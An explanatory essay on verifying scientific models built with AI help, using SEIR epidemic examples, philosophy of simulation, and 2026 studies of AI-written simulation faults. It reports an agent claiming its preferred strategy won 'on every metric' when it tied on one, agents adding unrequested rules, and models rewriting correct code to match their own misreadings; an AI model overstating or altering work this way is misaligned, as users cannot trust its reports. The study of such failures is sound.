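# What it means to verify a scientific model built with AI help

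## What is there to check in a scientific model, and where does AI come in?

A scientific model is a simplified description of some part of the world, precise enough to calculate with. Epidemiologists use models to estimate how many people a new virus will put in hospital, climate scientists use them to project rainfall, and economists use them to trace the effects of a tax. Most of these models are now computer programs, because nobody can solve their equations on paper. A run of such a program is called a simulation. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) points out that a simulation only establishes what follows, approximately, from the model, its parameters, its starting conditions and its numerical method. It does not establish that the world behaves the same way.

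AI systems now help build these programs, and they work fast. *AI for Science*, a workshop at the large machine-learning conference NeurIPS, describes a bottleneck in which AI produces scientific results faster than people can verify them, often where the true answer is "expensive, delayed, incomplete, or unavailable". Before asking how to verify a model, it helps to see how many separate things in it can be wrong.

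### An epidemic in four equations

The SEIR model, a standard small model of an epidemic, sorts a population into four groups: susceptible people (S), who can still catch the disease; exposed people (E), who have caught it but cannot yet pass it on; infectious people (I); and recovered people (R), who are immune. Four equations give the daily change in each group, written here in the notation of Datta, Guan and colleagues' *Agentic Framework for Epidemiological Modeling* (2026).

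| Group | Change per day | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Susceptible | dS/dt = −βSI/N | people leave when they catch the infection |
| Exposed | dE/dt = βSI/N − σE | the same people arrive, and leave when they become infectious |
| Infectious | dI/dt = σE − γI | they arrive from the exposed group and leave on recovery |
| Recovered | dR/dt = γI | they arrive and stay |

In an example town of N = 1,000 people, the transmission rate β is 0.5 per day, so one infectious person infects half a person a day on average while everyone else is susceptible. The factor S/N lowers that number as susceptible people become scarce. The progression rate σ is 1/3 per day, so people become infectious three days after catching the disease, on average. The recovery rate γ is 0.2 per day, so they stay infectious for five days on average. The basic reproduction number R0, the number of people one case infects in a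 wholly susceptible population, is the transmission rate times the mean infectious period: 0.5 × 5 = 2.5.

The equations also fix how many people catch the disease before it dies out. Divide the first equation by S, substitute (1/γ) dR/dt for I using the fourth, and add up both sides over the whole epidemic. If almost everyone is susceptible at the start, the result is the final-size equation, for which *Quantifying the transmission potential of pandemic influenza* (2007) gives the steps:

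ln(1 − p) = −R0 × p

Here p is the fraction of the population that ever catches the disease. For R0 = 2.5 the solution is about 0.89, or some 893 people out of 1,000. The progression rate σ no longer appears in the calculation, so a longer exposed stage delays an epidemic but doesn't change its size. *Epidemic spreading* (2020) derives this result in a similar way. Most models in use are too complicated for this kind of shortcut.

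### From a picture to a claim

NASA wrote a standard for models partly in response to the investigation of the Columbia space shuttle accident. The current version, *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024), separates three things that people call "the model" in everyday speech. The conceptual model is the set of assumptions and descriptions that represent the real system. The mathematical model is the equations, with their starting values and data. The computational model is the version that runs. Mistakes can also occur in the numerical methods, inputs, outputs and conclusions.

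The first thing to check is whether the model's picture of the system leaves out something important. The simple SEIR model assumes that everyone in town is equally likely to meet everyone else and that immunity never fades. In *Driving Epidemic Models with AI Agents*, Gozzi, Cattuto and Vespignani (2026) asked an AI agent to model a virus spreading in Italy with the same R0 of 2.5, a three-day latent period and five infectious days. Their model has age groups that meet at home, at work, at school and in the community. In the run they print in full, 80.4% of the population catches the virus if nobody is vaccinated, against 89% in the simple model. These figures can differ without a bug in either model, because the models make different assumptions, mainly about who meets whom.

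Turning the picture into equations can introduce errors, such as a missing term, a wrong sign, or an arrow that leads to the wrong group. Numerical approximation can introduce more. The equations describe continuous change, but a computer moves in steps. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013) explains, the program therefore approximates their solution to an acceptable accuracy rather than solving them exactly. The simplest method multiplies each rate by the length of the step and adds the result to the group. This works well for the town of 1,000 with steps of a tenth of a day, but with steps of six days, recovery removes 0.2 × 6 = 1.2 times the infectious group, which is more people than the group contains.

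Even when the mathematics is sound, a mistyped variable can make the code wrong. Correct code can also receive the wrong inputs. In the Italian model, a table of contacts between age groups effectively multiplies the transmission rate by about 13.9, so the agent had to enter a rate of about 0.036 to get an R0 of 2.5. If it had copied the rate of 0.5 from the simple model, R0 would have been about 35.

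Outputs need care too, because someone has to reduce thousands of daily numbers to a few. The software that Gozzi and colleagues used has a built-in measure of the fraction of people infected, but it does not apply when vaccinated people can still catch the disease. In all four runs, the agent added up the new infections instead, as instructed.

The last thing to check is the claim drawn from the results. In the same printed run, the agent concluded that rapid vaccination beat a slower rollout combined with contact restrictions "on every metric". But the two strategies tied on one metric, the number of days with overfull hospitals, which was zero for both. The agent had also chosen the two vaccination rates itself, 1% and 0.5% a day, because the request said only "high" and "moderate". A health ministry could not rely much on that comparison, however well the program ran. Gozzi and colleagues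 themselves warn that the agent's report gives more digits than the assumptions support.

### Verification, validation and calibration

Verification means checking that the code computes what the intended equations and rules say, or, in the usual slogan King gives, that we are solving the equations right. This requires a specification, a statement of what the model should compute that is complete enough to test against. For the town of 1,000, the four equations, the three rates, the starting numbers and a required accuracy would be enough. Validation means checking that the model represents the real system well enough for a stated purpose, which King's slogan calls solving the right equations.

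The phrase "for a stated purpose" matters because a model can be good enough for one job and useless for another. NASA likewise defines validation in terms of a model's intended uses. The four-equation model might give a fair first estimate of how fast a virus will spread through a town, but it can't be used to decide whether to close the schools, because it doesn't include them.

Verification has two parts. Code verification checks that the program carries out the intended algorithm, and solution verification checks that the algorithm comes close enough to the true solution of the equations. Both are easier with a test oracle, which is any source of the correct output for a given input, such as an exact solution or a trusted program. The final-size equation is an oracle for one number from the SEIR model. (Philosophers dispute whether "verify" is the right word for any of this.)

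Software engineers sometimes have a complete specification and an excellent oracle. In *Building to the Test* (2026), coding agents receive a working interactive data table and have to rebuild it in a different web framework. A hidden set of 222 tests compares the copy with the original, which passes all of them. The intended behaviour is unambiguous because it is whatever the original does.

Scientific modellers rarely have a complete specification to check a program against. In *Can LLM Agents Improve Imperfect Earth System Model Parameterizations?*, Lamb (2026) asked ten language models to program published formulas for how cloud droplets collide and grow into rain. For one scheme, the models received Parts I and II of a 1974 series of papers, but not Part IV, which contains the rate equations. Most of the resulting programs still ran, conserved mass and stayed stable, but those properties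 are far from enough to specify the scheme.

Calibration is a third activity, and people often mistake it for validation. It means adjusting a model's parameters so that its output fits data better. But a flexible model can fit data for the wrong reasons. Datta and colleagues found AI-built epidemic models that had the wrong structure but produced curves that looked right, because their adjustable parameters partly made up for the mistake. For this reason, King insists that validation use data that was not already used for calibration.

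Lamb followed that rule, tuning the rain formulas on one set of cases and judging them on 100 others. The tuning also changed the ranking. Neural networks had looked better than several older formulas with their published coefficients, but much of that advantage shrank or vanished once Lamb tuned the older formulas to the same data. Instruments cannot yet follow droplets colliding inside a real cloud, so Lamb's reference was a more detailed simulation. A close match shows that a formula needing less computation imitates that simulation, but not how well the simulation imitates real clouds.

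### What AI does in a model

The most familiar job for AI is programming. A coding agent is an AI system that writes, runs and revises code over many steps. Guided by an expert, one such agent translated four published rain schemes into a common framework for Lamb, with five prompts and less than an hour of the expert's time. The translation took some judgement because the schemes use different variables, units and conventions. *legoESM* (Gentine, Balwada and colleagues, 2026) describes a far larger project, a model of the atmosphere, ocean, land and sea ice. Coding agents wrote almost all of the program, while human scientists wrote the specification and decided the scientific logic.

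AI can also choose a model's groups, the flows between them and the parameter values. The agent in the Italian study wrote no simulation code and only filled in a settings file for existing, tested software. This removes many chances for coding errors, but the agent still makes modelling choices. Given the same request four times, it chose the same basic structure but different vaccination rates, start dates and contact restrictions. Datta and colleagues give AI more of the work. Their system turns a written scenario into a diagram of the groups and flows, turns the diagram into equations and code, and fits the parameters to data.

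A different use of AI puts a learned component inside the model itself. Climate modellers do this for processes such as cloud formation, which happen on scales too small for a global model to resolve. King writes the general form as

dx/dt = f_known(x, θ) + f_unknown(x)

where x is the state of the system and θ stands for the parameters of the established theory. The known part comes from that theory. The unknown part is a function, often a neural network, that a computer fits to data. Gentine and colleagues allow users to replace anything from a single process to the whole atmosphere in this way.

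When part of a model is learned from data, what there is to verify changes. A reader can compare the code for recovery, γI, with the equation on the page, but a neural network has no such equation, so a specification has to define its behavior by setting how closely it must match its data and which physical rules, such as conservation of mass, it must obey. The training also has to be checked. When Lamb had an agent rebuild a published network for rain formation, the agent reproduced the network's design and training objective but not its reported performance over longer simulations. The main difficulty was reproducing the training procedure.

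One project can combine all of these uses. Lamb also had an agent propose and program a new neural component that obeyed conservation of mass by design. The work took 131 prompts and about 22 hours of expert time, and the component was less accurate than several older schemes. Studies have measured how often AI-written models go wrong, and the rates vary a good deal with the task and the AI system.

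### Four faults in the epidemic model

Suppose that someone asks a coding agent for the SEIR program, starting with one infectious person and 999 susceptible ones, and that the finished model has one of these faults:

1. The missing division. The program computes infections as βSI and leaves out the division by N. In a town of 1,000 this makes the infection term 1,000 times too large, and the first infectious person starts infecting people at a rate of about 500 a day. The slip is an easy one. Some texts, *Epidemic spreading* among them, count fractions of the population instead of people, and in that form the equations need no N.

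2. The missing inflow. People leave the susceptible group when they catch the disease, but the term that should add them to the exposed group is absent. Two or three people drop out of the model altogether, and no epidemic follows.

3. The exchanged rates. The program uses 0.2 for progression and 1/3 for recovery. The mean infectious period falls from five days to three, R0 falls from 2.5 to 1.5, and about 58% of the town catches the disease instead of 89%. The whole of that difference comes from the recovery rate, since the progression rate affects only the timing.

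4. The wrong infectious period. The program does exactly what the equations and the chosen rates require. The real virus, however, keeps people infectious for eight days, not five. If the transmission rate is still 0.5, the true R0 is 4 and about 98% of the town would catch the disease, while the program goes on predicting 89%.

With the rates swapped or the wrong infectious period, the number of infectious people still rises, peaks and falls as it would in a real outbreak. Engineers call it a silent failure when a run finishes and looks plausible but solves the wrong problem or gives the wrong numbers.

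## Can a model be verified when nobody knows the right answer?

Silent failures go unnoticed because there is often nothing to compare the output with. *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences* (Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz, 1994) argues that nobody can verify a model of a natural system, however much data they collect. At the time, modellers were using groundwater models to judge whether nuclear waste could be stored safely under Yucca Mountain in Nevada, and they often called such models "verified".

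They define verifying a claim as showing that it is true. They think this is possible only in a closed system, such as a mathematical proof, where someone has established every component independently. An aquifer isn't a closed system in this sense, because a modeller needs a value for how easily water passes through the rock in every block of the model, and usually has measurements from only a few places, made at a much smaller scale. Drilling everywhere wouldn't help, because closely spaced holes would change the flow of the water.

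Comparing the model with data doesn't solve the problem. If the two disagree, something is wrong, but it could be the theory or any of the supporting assumptions. If they agree, a different model might agree just as well. This happens even with the four-equation epidemic model. Early in an outbreak almost everyone is susceptible, and the exposed and infectious groups both grow in proportion to e^(rt), where r is the daily growth rate. Substituting this into the second and third equations gives

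(r + σ)(r + γ) = βσ

For the town of 1,000, r is about 0.147, so infections double every 4.7 days. In a second model, people stay infectious for eight days instead of five, and the transmission rate is about 0.39 instead of 0.5. Infections still double every 4.7 days, so early case counts fit both models equally well. But R0 is 3.1 in the second model, and 95% of the town eventually catches the disease instead of 89%.

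Oreskes and her co-authors also warn that two errors can cancel out unnoticed. In the program with the exchanged rates, for example, people stay infectious for three days instead of five. A modeller would normally calibrate the transmission rate to reported infections, which here would raise it from 0.5 to about 0.83. R0 is then 0.83 × 3 = 2.5 again, and the faulty program reproduces the outbreak's growth and its final size of 89%. But it still puts the number of people infectious at any one time about 40% too low, which would matter to anyone planning isolation beds.

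For these reasons, Oreskes and colleagues prefer to say that a good match confirms a model. Confirmation grows with the number and variety of matches, but it never becomes proof. They cite a review of five studies in which hydrologists compared a groundwater model's forecast with what had happened. None of the five models had predicted accurately, either because the picture of the system was wrong or because conditions had changed. Five is a small number, but modellers had calibrated these models to past data, and fitting that data well did not make the forecasts accurate.

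### Checking code against equations

Engineers who build simulations use "verification" in a narrower sense. Jebeile and Ardourel, in *Verification & Validation of Simulations against Holism*, quote a standard definition by William Oberkampf and Timothy Trucano, which leaves the fit between model and world to validation. Verification in this sense concerns only the mathematics and code, so the missing boreholes don't prevent it.

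Oreskes and colleagues agree that an algorithm inside a model may be verifiable, and they call comparing a program with exact solutions a critical step. But they would rather call this comparison "bench-marking" than verification, because two calculations can agree with each other and both be wrong about nature. To that extent the disagreement is about terminology, but the word matters when a government agency tells the public that its model is "verified".

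The narrower kind of verification can use the final-size equation to check the program's output. With the intended rates, the program should report that about 893 people out of 1,000 catch the disease. The programs with the missing division, the missing inflow and the exchanged rates all report different numbers, so they fail. The program with the wrong infectious period passes, as it should, because it computes what the specification requires and the mistake is about the virus. But the check can also miss coding errors. The progression rate doesn't affect the final size, so a program that used 1/30 for it instead of 1/3 would pass too.

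Oreskes and colleagues have a second objection, which the engineers' definition does not remove. Scientists build numerical models to go beyond the cases that have exact solutions, and a program's match with those solutions does not verify its results in other cases.

The computer scientist Elaine Weyuker described the same difficulty for software in general in *On Testing Non-Testable Programs* (1982). She called a program non-testable if it has no test oracle, or if working out the correct output is too hard in practice. Some programs are non-testable because people wrote them to find an answer they did not have. Others produce more output than anyone can check. A tester who has an oracle may also be mistaken about what the program should do, and so approve wrong results.

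Weyuker still saw value in testing such programs. A tester can often see that an answer is impossible without knowing the right one. For example, if people can catch a disease only once, an epidemic in a town of 1,000 can't infect 1,200 of them. Testers can also have someone else write a second program to the same specification and compare the outputs. Later researchers added many techniques that need no oracle, such as testing metamorphic relations, which are known relations between the outputs of different runs.

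A missing oracle is a different problem from a missing specification. Code with a complete specification is either right or wrong, and a modeller can gather evidence about which even without an oracle. But if the specification is missing, there may be no right answer. In the Italian study, for example, no test of the code could show whether the agent chose the correct "high" vaccination rate, because nobody had decided what "high" meant.

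### When code and tuning are hard to separate

Some philosophers accept the engineers' definition but doubt that anyone can apply it to a large model. Eric Winsberg, whose argument Jebeile and Ardourel set out, points out that modellers rarely have a mathematical proof that the output of a complex, nonlinear model is close to the true solution of its equations. In practice, they judge the equations, the numerical method and the code together, by whether the results agree with known cases, physical intuition and data. If the results disagree, modellers can't tell which part is wrong, and if they agree, errors in different parts may have cancelled out. Philosophers call this view holism.

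Modellers sometimes choose their equations to suit the computer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions the Arakawa operator, a mathematical device from atmospheric modelling, where the choice of equations helps to cancel errors from dividing time and space into steps. It is then hard to say what it would mean to verify the solution first and validate the equations afterwards.

Lenhard and Winsberg (2010), in *Holism, entrenchment, and the future of climate model pluralism*, argue that identifying which part of a global climate model is responsible for a success or failure is extremely difficult or even impossible. Lenhard (2016), in *Holism, or the Erosion of Modularity*, attributes much of this difficulty to tuning. The cloud component of a climate model typically has more than two dozen adjustable numbers, most of them without a clear physical meaning. Modellers choose their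 values by how the whole model behaves, such as its average cloud cover in the tropics. A number that gives good results may therefore be compensating for a bug elsewhere, as the transmission rate of 0.83 did for the exchanged rates.

Lenhard also points to kluges, which are clumsy fixes that work for reasons nobody fully understands. At one engineering laboratory he visited, researchers were simulating a chemical plant using commercial software that had a poor reputation and whose code they could not see. They changed their own code around it until the whole simulation gave the expected results in known cases. He thinks kluges multiply where people build on other people's software and where changes take little effort. Coding agents greatly reduce that effort, so an agent that keeps editing a model until the output looks right could fill it with kluges in an afternoon.

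Scientists can sometimes trace an error in a climate model to its source, contrary to the strong form of holism. O'Loughlin (2023), in *Diagnosing errors in climate model intercomparisons*, describes how scientists at the National Center for Atmospheric Research found that their model's surface temperatures were too high when they gave it new emissions data. They ran it nearly 300 times in different configurations and traced the problem mainly to the way it produced clouds in response to airborne particles. A holist could reply that the clouds were at fault only in combination with the rest of the model. O'Loughlin points out that this reply would work against any diagnosis, which would make looking at evidence unnecessary. He seems right. Still, the scientists started searching because they saw that the temperatures were wrong, and a silent failure has no visible error to prompt a search.

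Margaret Morrison, another philosopher of science, replied to Winsberg that mathematics can do more than he thinks. Analysts can sometimes show in advance that a numerical method is consistent, meaning the error in a single step vanishes as the steps shrink, and stable, meaning the results stay within bounds. For a large class of methods for linear equations, these two properties together guarantee that the output approaches the exact solution. This guarantee does not cover the equations of the atmosphere, which are nonlinear.

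Jebeile and Ardourel also discuss formal methods, which use logic to prove that a program has some property. Such a proof can cover every possible input, so it doesn't require knowing the right output for any of them. Their main example is ADCIRC, a model that the US Army Corps of Engineers uses to study flooding from hurricanes. It represents the land and seafloor as a mesh of triangles. John Baugh and Alper Altuntas used the program Alloy to search all meshes up to a set size for certain defects, such as two regions joined only at a single point, and found none. They also checked the rules for when a triangle changes from dry to wet. These checks are impressive for a complicated nonlinear model, but they don't verify the whole model, because a well-formed mesh doesn't guarantee that the computed water levels are accurate.

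Formal methods were already fairly common before coding agents arrived. In a 2017 survey of 283 people who work with simulations, 21% named them as their way of verifying models and 36% named systematic trial and error, although some of the 21% may have been counting ordinary software tools. The specification is a harder limit, because a proof needs a precise logical statement of what the program should do. *The Need for Verification in AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* (Cornelio, Ito and colleagues, 2025) warns that translating an informal problem into formal statements can introduce errors unless a person checks the translation. It also notes that the natural sciences have no agreed set of axioms to prove things from, which matters more for checking the equations themselves than for checking code against given equations.

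Jebeile and Ardourel give the simplest and most useful reply to Lenhard. They observe that modellers may well alternate between tuning and testing, but once they have settled on the values, they can hold them fixed and verify the code again. This works for the program with the exchanged rates. With the calibrated transmission rate of 0.83 and the specification's recovery rate of 0.2, R0 should be about 4.2, and the final-size equation gives 98%. The program gives 89%, which exposes the fault that calibration had hidden. This check is possible only because someone wrote down the intended rates separately from the program. It would be impossible if an agent's code were the only record of the intended model.

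The two sides are now closer than they look. Lenhard says that holism comes in degrees, and Winsberg has conceded that separate verification is more or less achievable in some engineering work, such as simulations of the safety of nuclear weapons. Separate verification is easy for a small epidemic model with a written specification, but a modeller can separate only some parts of a climate model that has been tuned for decades.

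### Good enough for what?

Wendy Parker, a philosopher who writes about climate models, holds that we should assess whether a model is adequate for a particular purpose rather than whether it is true. A detailed numerical forecast may need stricter standards than a conclusion about how a class of systems tends to behave. The miscoded and recalibrated epidemic program would be adequate for estimating how many people will catch the disease but not for planning isolation beds. Its user can't know this without finding the fault, so adequacy for one purpose can't replace verification.

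Oreskes and colleagues were suspicious of this kind of standard. A group working on nuclear waste had proposed accepting any model good enough to show whether a site met the federal rules. Oreskes and colleagues replied that this assumes the rules themselves are good enough. They also worried that modellers would loosen the standard when the data proved too uncertain to meet it. Both are good reasons to decide on the purpose and the permitted error before anyone sees the results, and to name the person who decided. But a model still needs a purpose to be judged against, since no model is accurate enough for everything.

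### Trusting the process

Juan Durán and Nico Formanek gave a different answer in 2018, which they call computational reliabilism. They argue that scientists can be justified in believing a simulation's results if the process that produced them gives trustworthy results most of the time, even if nobody can follow what happens inside. The evidence that it does comes from outside the individual run and includes established testing methods, the competence of the experts involved and the history of similar simulations.

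The Stanford Encyclopedia reports two objections. The first is that each of these sources of trust has to be reliable too, and Durán and Formanek do not say where the chain ends. The second draws on work by John Symons and Jack Horner, who note that typical scientific software has more than 100 million possible paths through the code, far too many to test. Faults are not spread randomly over those paths, so a sample of successful runs may reveal little about the untested paths.

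A program's track record is harder to use when AI wrote the code. Oreskes and colleagues describe the groundwater program MODFLOW as widely used and extensively debugged, but a program that an AI agent has just written has no record of its own, so the only record available is the agent's. In *Hallucination, reliability, and the role of generative AI in science*, Rathkopf (2025) examines a related case, in which AI systems such as the weather forecaster GenCast produce the scientific output directly. He warns that past accuracy is weak evidence about new kinds of problem. On his account, such systems become reliable when scientists build theoretical constraints into the training and screen the outputs for errors.

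If the same holds for code, the relevant record is that of the whole arrangement: the agent, the specification, the tests and the people who supervise it. The rain schemes that an agent translated under Lamb's expert guidance are little evidence of what the same agent would do alone with a vague request. Any such record is also biased, because people can score an agent's past programs only where they could find out the right answer, and those tasks are the least like a new scientific model. So reliabilism does extend to AI-written code, but it can offer only a rough estimate of how often code from a given arrangement contains a fault, which a modeller can then update by running checks.

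### How much does a passed check prove?

Parker has also argued that a test of a simulation should be severe, meaning that the simulation would probably have failed it if the conclusion were false. For a check on code, a single number expresses this. The detection rate d is the share of faulty programs that the check catches. Let p be the probability that a program has a fault before the check, and suppose that the check raises no false alarms, so that every sound program passes. A fraction p(1 − d) of all programs are faulty and pass anyway, and a fraction 1 − p are sound and pass. The chance that a program still has a fault after passing is therefore

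p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p)

Suppose that agents write 1,000 programs and 400 of them have a fault, so that p = 0.4.

| Check | Sound programs that pass | Faulty programs that pass | Chance of a fault after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 600 | 400 | 40% |
| One check, d = 0.3 | 600 | 280 | 32% |
| Two independent checks, d = 0.3 each | 600 | 196 | 25% |
| Two checks that miss the same faults, d = 0.3 each | 600 | 280 | 32% |
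| One check, d = 0.95 | 600 | 20 | 3% |

If 40% of programs have a fault, passing a check that catches 30% of faulty programs lowers the chance of a fault only to 32%. It would take nine independent checks of that quality to do better than one that catches 95%. The starting probability matters just as much. If only 10% of programs have a fault, passing the same weak check lowers the chance to 7%. False alarms make a pass slightly weaker evidence, because fewer sound programs get through. In the 40% case, if the weak check also rejected one sound program in ten, the chance of a fault after a pass would be 34% instead of 32%.

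A second check that misses the same faults as the first adds nothing, however many tests it contains. An agent that tests its own work runs this risk. If it misreads the specification, it may build the same mistake into both the program and the tests, and the program will pass. A second AI system may not help much if it tends to make the same mistakes. Weyuker's idea of comparing two programs has the same weakness, since both can be wrong in the same way.

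The detection rate also depends on which faults the program contains. The final-size equation always detects the exchanged rates if the transmission rate is fixed, but never detects a wrong progression rate. A modeller can estimate d by seeding a working program with faults and counting how many the check detects. But the estimate could be far too high if the seeded faults are mostly missing terms and the agent's real mistakes are mostly wrong parameters.

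## What goes wrong when AI writes a scientific model?

In 2026, several teams measured how often AI-written models are wrong and which faults they contain. Faults that crash the program are easier to notice than those that let it finish with wrong results. *An Extensible Agentic Framework for Expert-Level Automation of Atomistic Simulations* (2026) gives an example from simulations of moving atoms, which advance in steps of a few femtoseconds (a femtosecond is a millionth of a billionth of a second). If the user asks for steps of 2 femtoseconds and the AI sets them to 1, the simulation only wastes computer time. If the AI sets them to 10, the program crashes at once. If it sets them to 3, the program finishes but gets the thermodynamics wrong, and the only way to find out is to inspect the script.

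### Simulations that run but solve the wrong problem

The most detailed measurement uses MooseBench, a set of 220 simulation requests described in *Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026). MOOSE is an open-source program for simulating problems such as heat flow, stress in solids and flow through porous rock. The simplest requests need only one equation, such as how a substance spreads through a thin membrane. One of the hardest involves simulating three chemicals along a tube while A turns into B and B turns into C. Each request comes with an expert-written reference file.

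MOOSE users don't program the equations themselves. They list the terms in an input file, and MOOSE adds them up and looks for a solution that makes the sum zero. For chemical A in the tube, the equation is

∂A/∂t − D ∂²A/∂x² + kA = 0

The first term is the change over time, the second is spreading at a rate set by D, and the third is the loss of A as it turns into B at rate k. Each term has its own entry in the file, and other entries fix what happens at the ends of the tube, so the equations can be worked out from the file without running it. Song and colleagues wrote a verifier that does this and compares every term, coefficient, boundary condition and starting value with the expert's reference. It marks each one as satisfied, violated or unresolved without using a language model.

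In May 2026, three language models wrote one file for each request. In November, the team tested newer models and asked each to write a specification before writing the file.

| Model | What it worked from | Files that ran, of 220 | Wrong problem | No violation found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | request | 145 | 59 (41%) | 59 | 27 |
| GPT-5.4 | request | 112 | 66 (59%) | 33 | 13 |
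| DeepSeek V4 Flash | request | 91 | 55 (60%) | 30 | 6 |
| GPT-5.4 | request and own specification | 132 | 75 (57%) | 39 | 18 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | request and own specification | 78 | 52 (67%) | 17 | 9 |
| GPT-6 Luna | request and own specification | 110 | 73 (66%) | 29 | 8 |
| GPT-6 Sol | request and own specification | 143 | 97 (68%) | 37 | 9 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | request and own specification | 133 | 40 (30%) | 75 | 18 |

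Two small open models, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, produced only 17 running files between them. The test for running was loose, since a file passed if MOOSE began solving it or went two seconds without an error. But the first three models did little better on files that ran to completion, 39–56% of which solved the wrong problem.

These rates are probably higher than a coding agent's would be in ordinary use, because the GPT models had their reasoning turned off and every model had to write the file in one attempt without running it. GPT-6.1 Terra's 30% shows how much the rate can vary between models of about the same age.

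A wrong problem could still have nearly the right solution, so Song and colleagues ran the first three models' files for 98 of the requests. Of these 294 files, 120 finished and had a solution that could be compared with the reference. Of the 63 that violated the reference, 56 had solutions more than 1% off, and the typical error was about as large as the solution itself. Only 6 of the 48 files that satisfied every check were more than 1% off. The two worst of these had the right equations but too coarse a grid, which the verifier does not check. Leaving out the undecided files, the verifier flagged 56 of the 62 files with solutions more than 1% off, or 90%.

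The team also tested the verifier on the expert references. It accepted all 962 harmless rewrites, such as renaming a variable or splitting one term into two. A simpler comparison of the files' entries would have flagged 742 of them. The team then introduced 1,313 faults, such as deleted terms, doubled coefficients and flipped signs. The verifier flagged 1,286 of these and accepted none of the other 27, which it either left undecided or could not turn back into equations.

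### When the specification is wrong

Outside a benchmark there is usually no expert reference, so Song and colleagues also tried the verifier with the specification each model had extracted from the request. Each model then had one chance to repair its file, using either the verifier's report or a plain instruction to review its own work.

GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-6 Luna produced worse files after receiving the verifier's report than after a plain instruction to review their own work. Their scores for the weighted share of requirements met were 0.018 to 0.048 lower on a scale from 0 to 1. Typically, the model had misread part of the request when writing the specification but had coded that part correctly in the file. The verifier reported the correct code as a violation, and the model changed it to match the misreading. This happened in 28 of the 35 cases in which GPT-5.4 mini's file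 got worse after the report. Running the files would not have revealed the damage, because slightly more of them ran after the report than after the self-review.

GPT-6 Sol and Qwen3-32B did better with the report than with self-review, even when they used specifications they had written themselves. For the other three models, the report became more useful than self-review once the team corrected the errors in their specifications. So the specification is the first thing for a person to check, and it is much shorter than the code.

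### Factory models built by agents

Agents that can run and fix their models make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones are harder to see. In *Agentic discrete-event simulation for manufacturing system design*, Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira (2026) gave 18 tasks, ranging from a single machine to two real production lines, to Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5. The agents worked in Claude Code with a factory simulator called SimuLean, and had up to 30 minutes and 150 tool calls per attempt. The researchers repeated each task three times in each set-up, because the same request can produce a sound model one time and a faulty one the next.

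The researchers built a reference model for every task and set the pass mark in advance. An agent's model had to match the reference to within 5% on output and how busy each machine was, and to within 15% on queues and waiting times. In 243 attempts, the agents built 207 valid models. Six attempts hit a limit on the amount of text processed, and the other 30 produced models that ran normally but were wrong. These were about 13% of the finished models, and a standard check that a model builds and completes a short run caught none of them.

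Half of the 30 errors were the same mistake. The task included breaks for an operator, but the agents stopped only the two machines during the break, not the operator. The simulator therefore counted the break as work and reported the operator as busy 94% of the time instead of 88%. Output and queues were correct, so a user who checked only those would have missed the error.

Nine more errors came from one badly worded request. It used the phrase "demand has doubled", but the starting model already included the doubling, and all nine attempts doubled demand again. These errors were at least partly due to the wording, and the agents had nobody to ask. In the remaining six errors, the agents confused time units three times, twice added a priority rule that nobody had requested, and once handled a forklift incorrectly.

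Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira then wrote eight checks on a model's behaviour, for example that parts do not disappear and that nobody works at a stopped machine. The checks flagged 16 of the 30 wrong models, but also 21 of the 207 valid ones. In 15 of those 16 wrong models, the fault involved the operator's break. The sixteenth had the wrong time unit, and a false alarm happened to flag it. The researchers had also seen the agents' failures before they wrote the checks. Of 45 faults that they planted, the eight checks caught 11, the build-and-run check caught 4, and comparison with the reference model caught 32.

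A clearer request might have prevented the most common error. When Opus wrote six of the tasks from scratch in Python, all 18 attempts were valid, compared with 15 of 18 in the simulator. All three failures involved the operator's break. The Python version of that task defined "busy" as "busy working on a part", which almost rules out the mistake.

### Rewriting a climate component

In Lamb's study of rain formulas, ten language models each tried ten times to program each of four published schemes. The models were three Gemini models (up to Gemini 4 Argon), three Claude 5.5 models and four GPT models (up to GPT-6 Astra). Each attempt was a single call with no expert help. The programs had to run, conserve mass, stay stable for six simulated hours and allow automatic differentiation, which is useful for tuning.

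For the simplest scheme, 99 of 100 programs passed, and for two others, 94 and 85 did. Even for the scheme whose rate equations were missing from the papers provided, 74 passed.

Expert supervision helped, but the expert still had to find mistakes. In the guided translation of the four schemes, which used the older Claude Opus 4.8, the expert used two of the five prompts to point out defects. For the new neural component, 14 of the 131 prompts were used this way.

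Lamb also asked the ten models to invent rain formulas and improve them over four rounds of automatic feedback. The typical error fell for eight of the ten, but the improvement was statistically clear for only one. For half of the models, the best formula from four separate attempts was at least as good as a typical refined formula.

Of the 100 refined formulas, 19 beat the best human scheme with its published coefficients, but only two beat it after Lamb retuned it. The better of those two was a modified version of the human scheme. Its error in rain mass was 0.16, against 0.18 for the retuned original, but the retuned original did slightly better on a second measure of the same error. That is close to a tie, even for the best of 100 candidates. The agents were much better at meeting a list of requirements than at improving accuracy.

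### Five kinds of error

The failures in these studies fall into five groups. The table sorts the 180 wrong files from the first three MooseBench models and the 30 wrong factory models. A MooseBench file can appear in several rows.

| Kind of error | MooseBench files | Factory models |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong equation or rule | 30 with a wrong, missing or extra term | 16 (operator's break, forklift) |
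| Wrong boundary or input | 83 with a wrong boundary condition, 24 with a wrong starting value | 9 (demand doubled twice) |
| Wrong number | 104 with a wrong coefficient | 3 (time units) |
| Unrequested simplification or addition | no separate count | 2 (extra priority rule) |
| Result adjusted to look right | not visible in an input file | none reported |

Wrong equations are the hardest for a newcomer to notice. Chiang and He (2026), in *False Summit and Silent Drift*, describe a researcher with no experience of MOOSE who used AI to simulate how graphene, a one-atom-thick sheet of carbon, grows on copper foil. The assistants were GPT-5.4, later replaced by GPT-5.5, and Claude Opus 4.6. Carbon from methane gas should settle on the foil at a rate

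J = k pⁿ (1 − θ)^α

where p is the pressure of the methane, θ is the share of the foil already covered, and k, n and α are constants. The factor (1 − θ)^α slows the growth as bare copper runs out. Claude left it out and also inverted a formula for the density of the gas. With these and related errors, the foil filled up about 200 times too fast.

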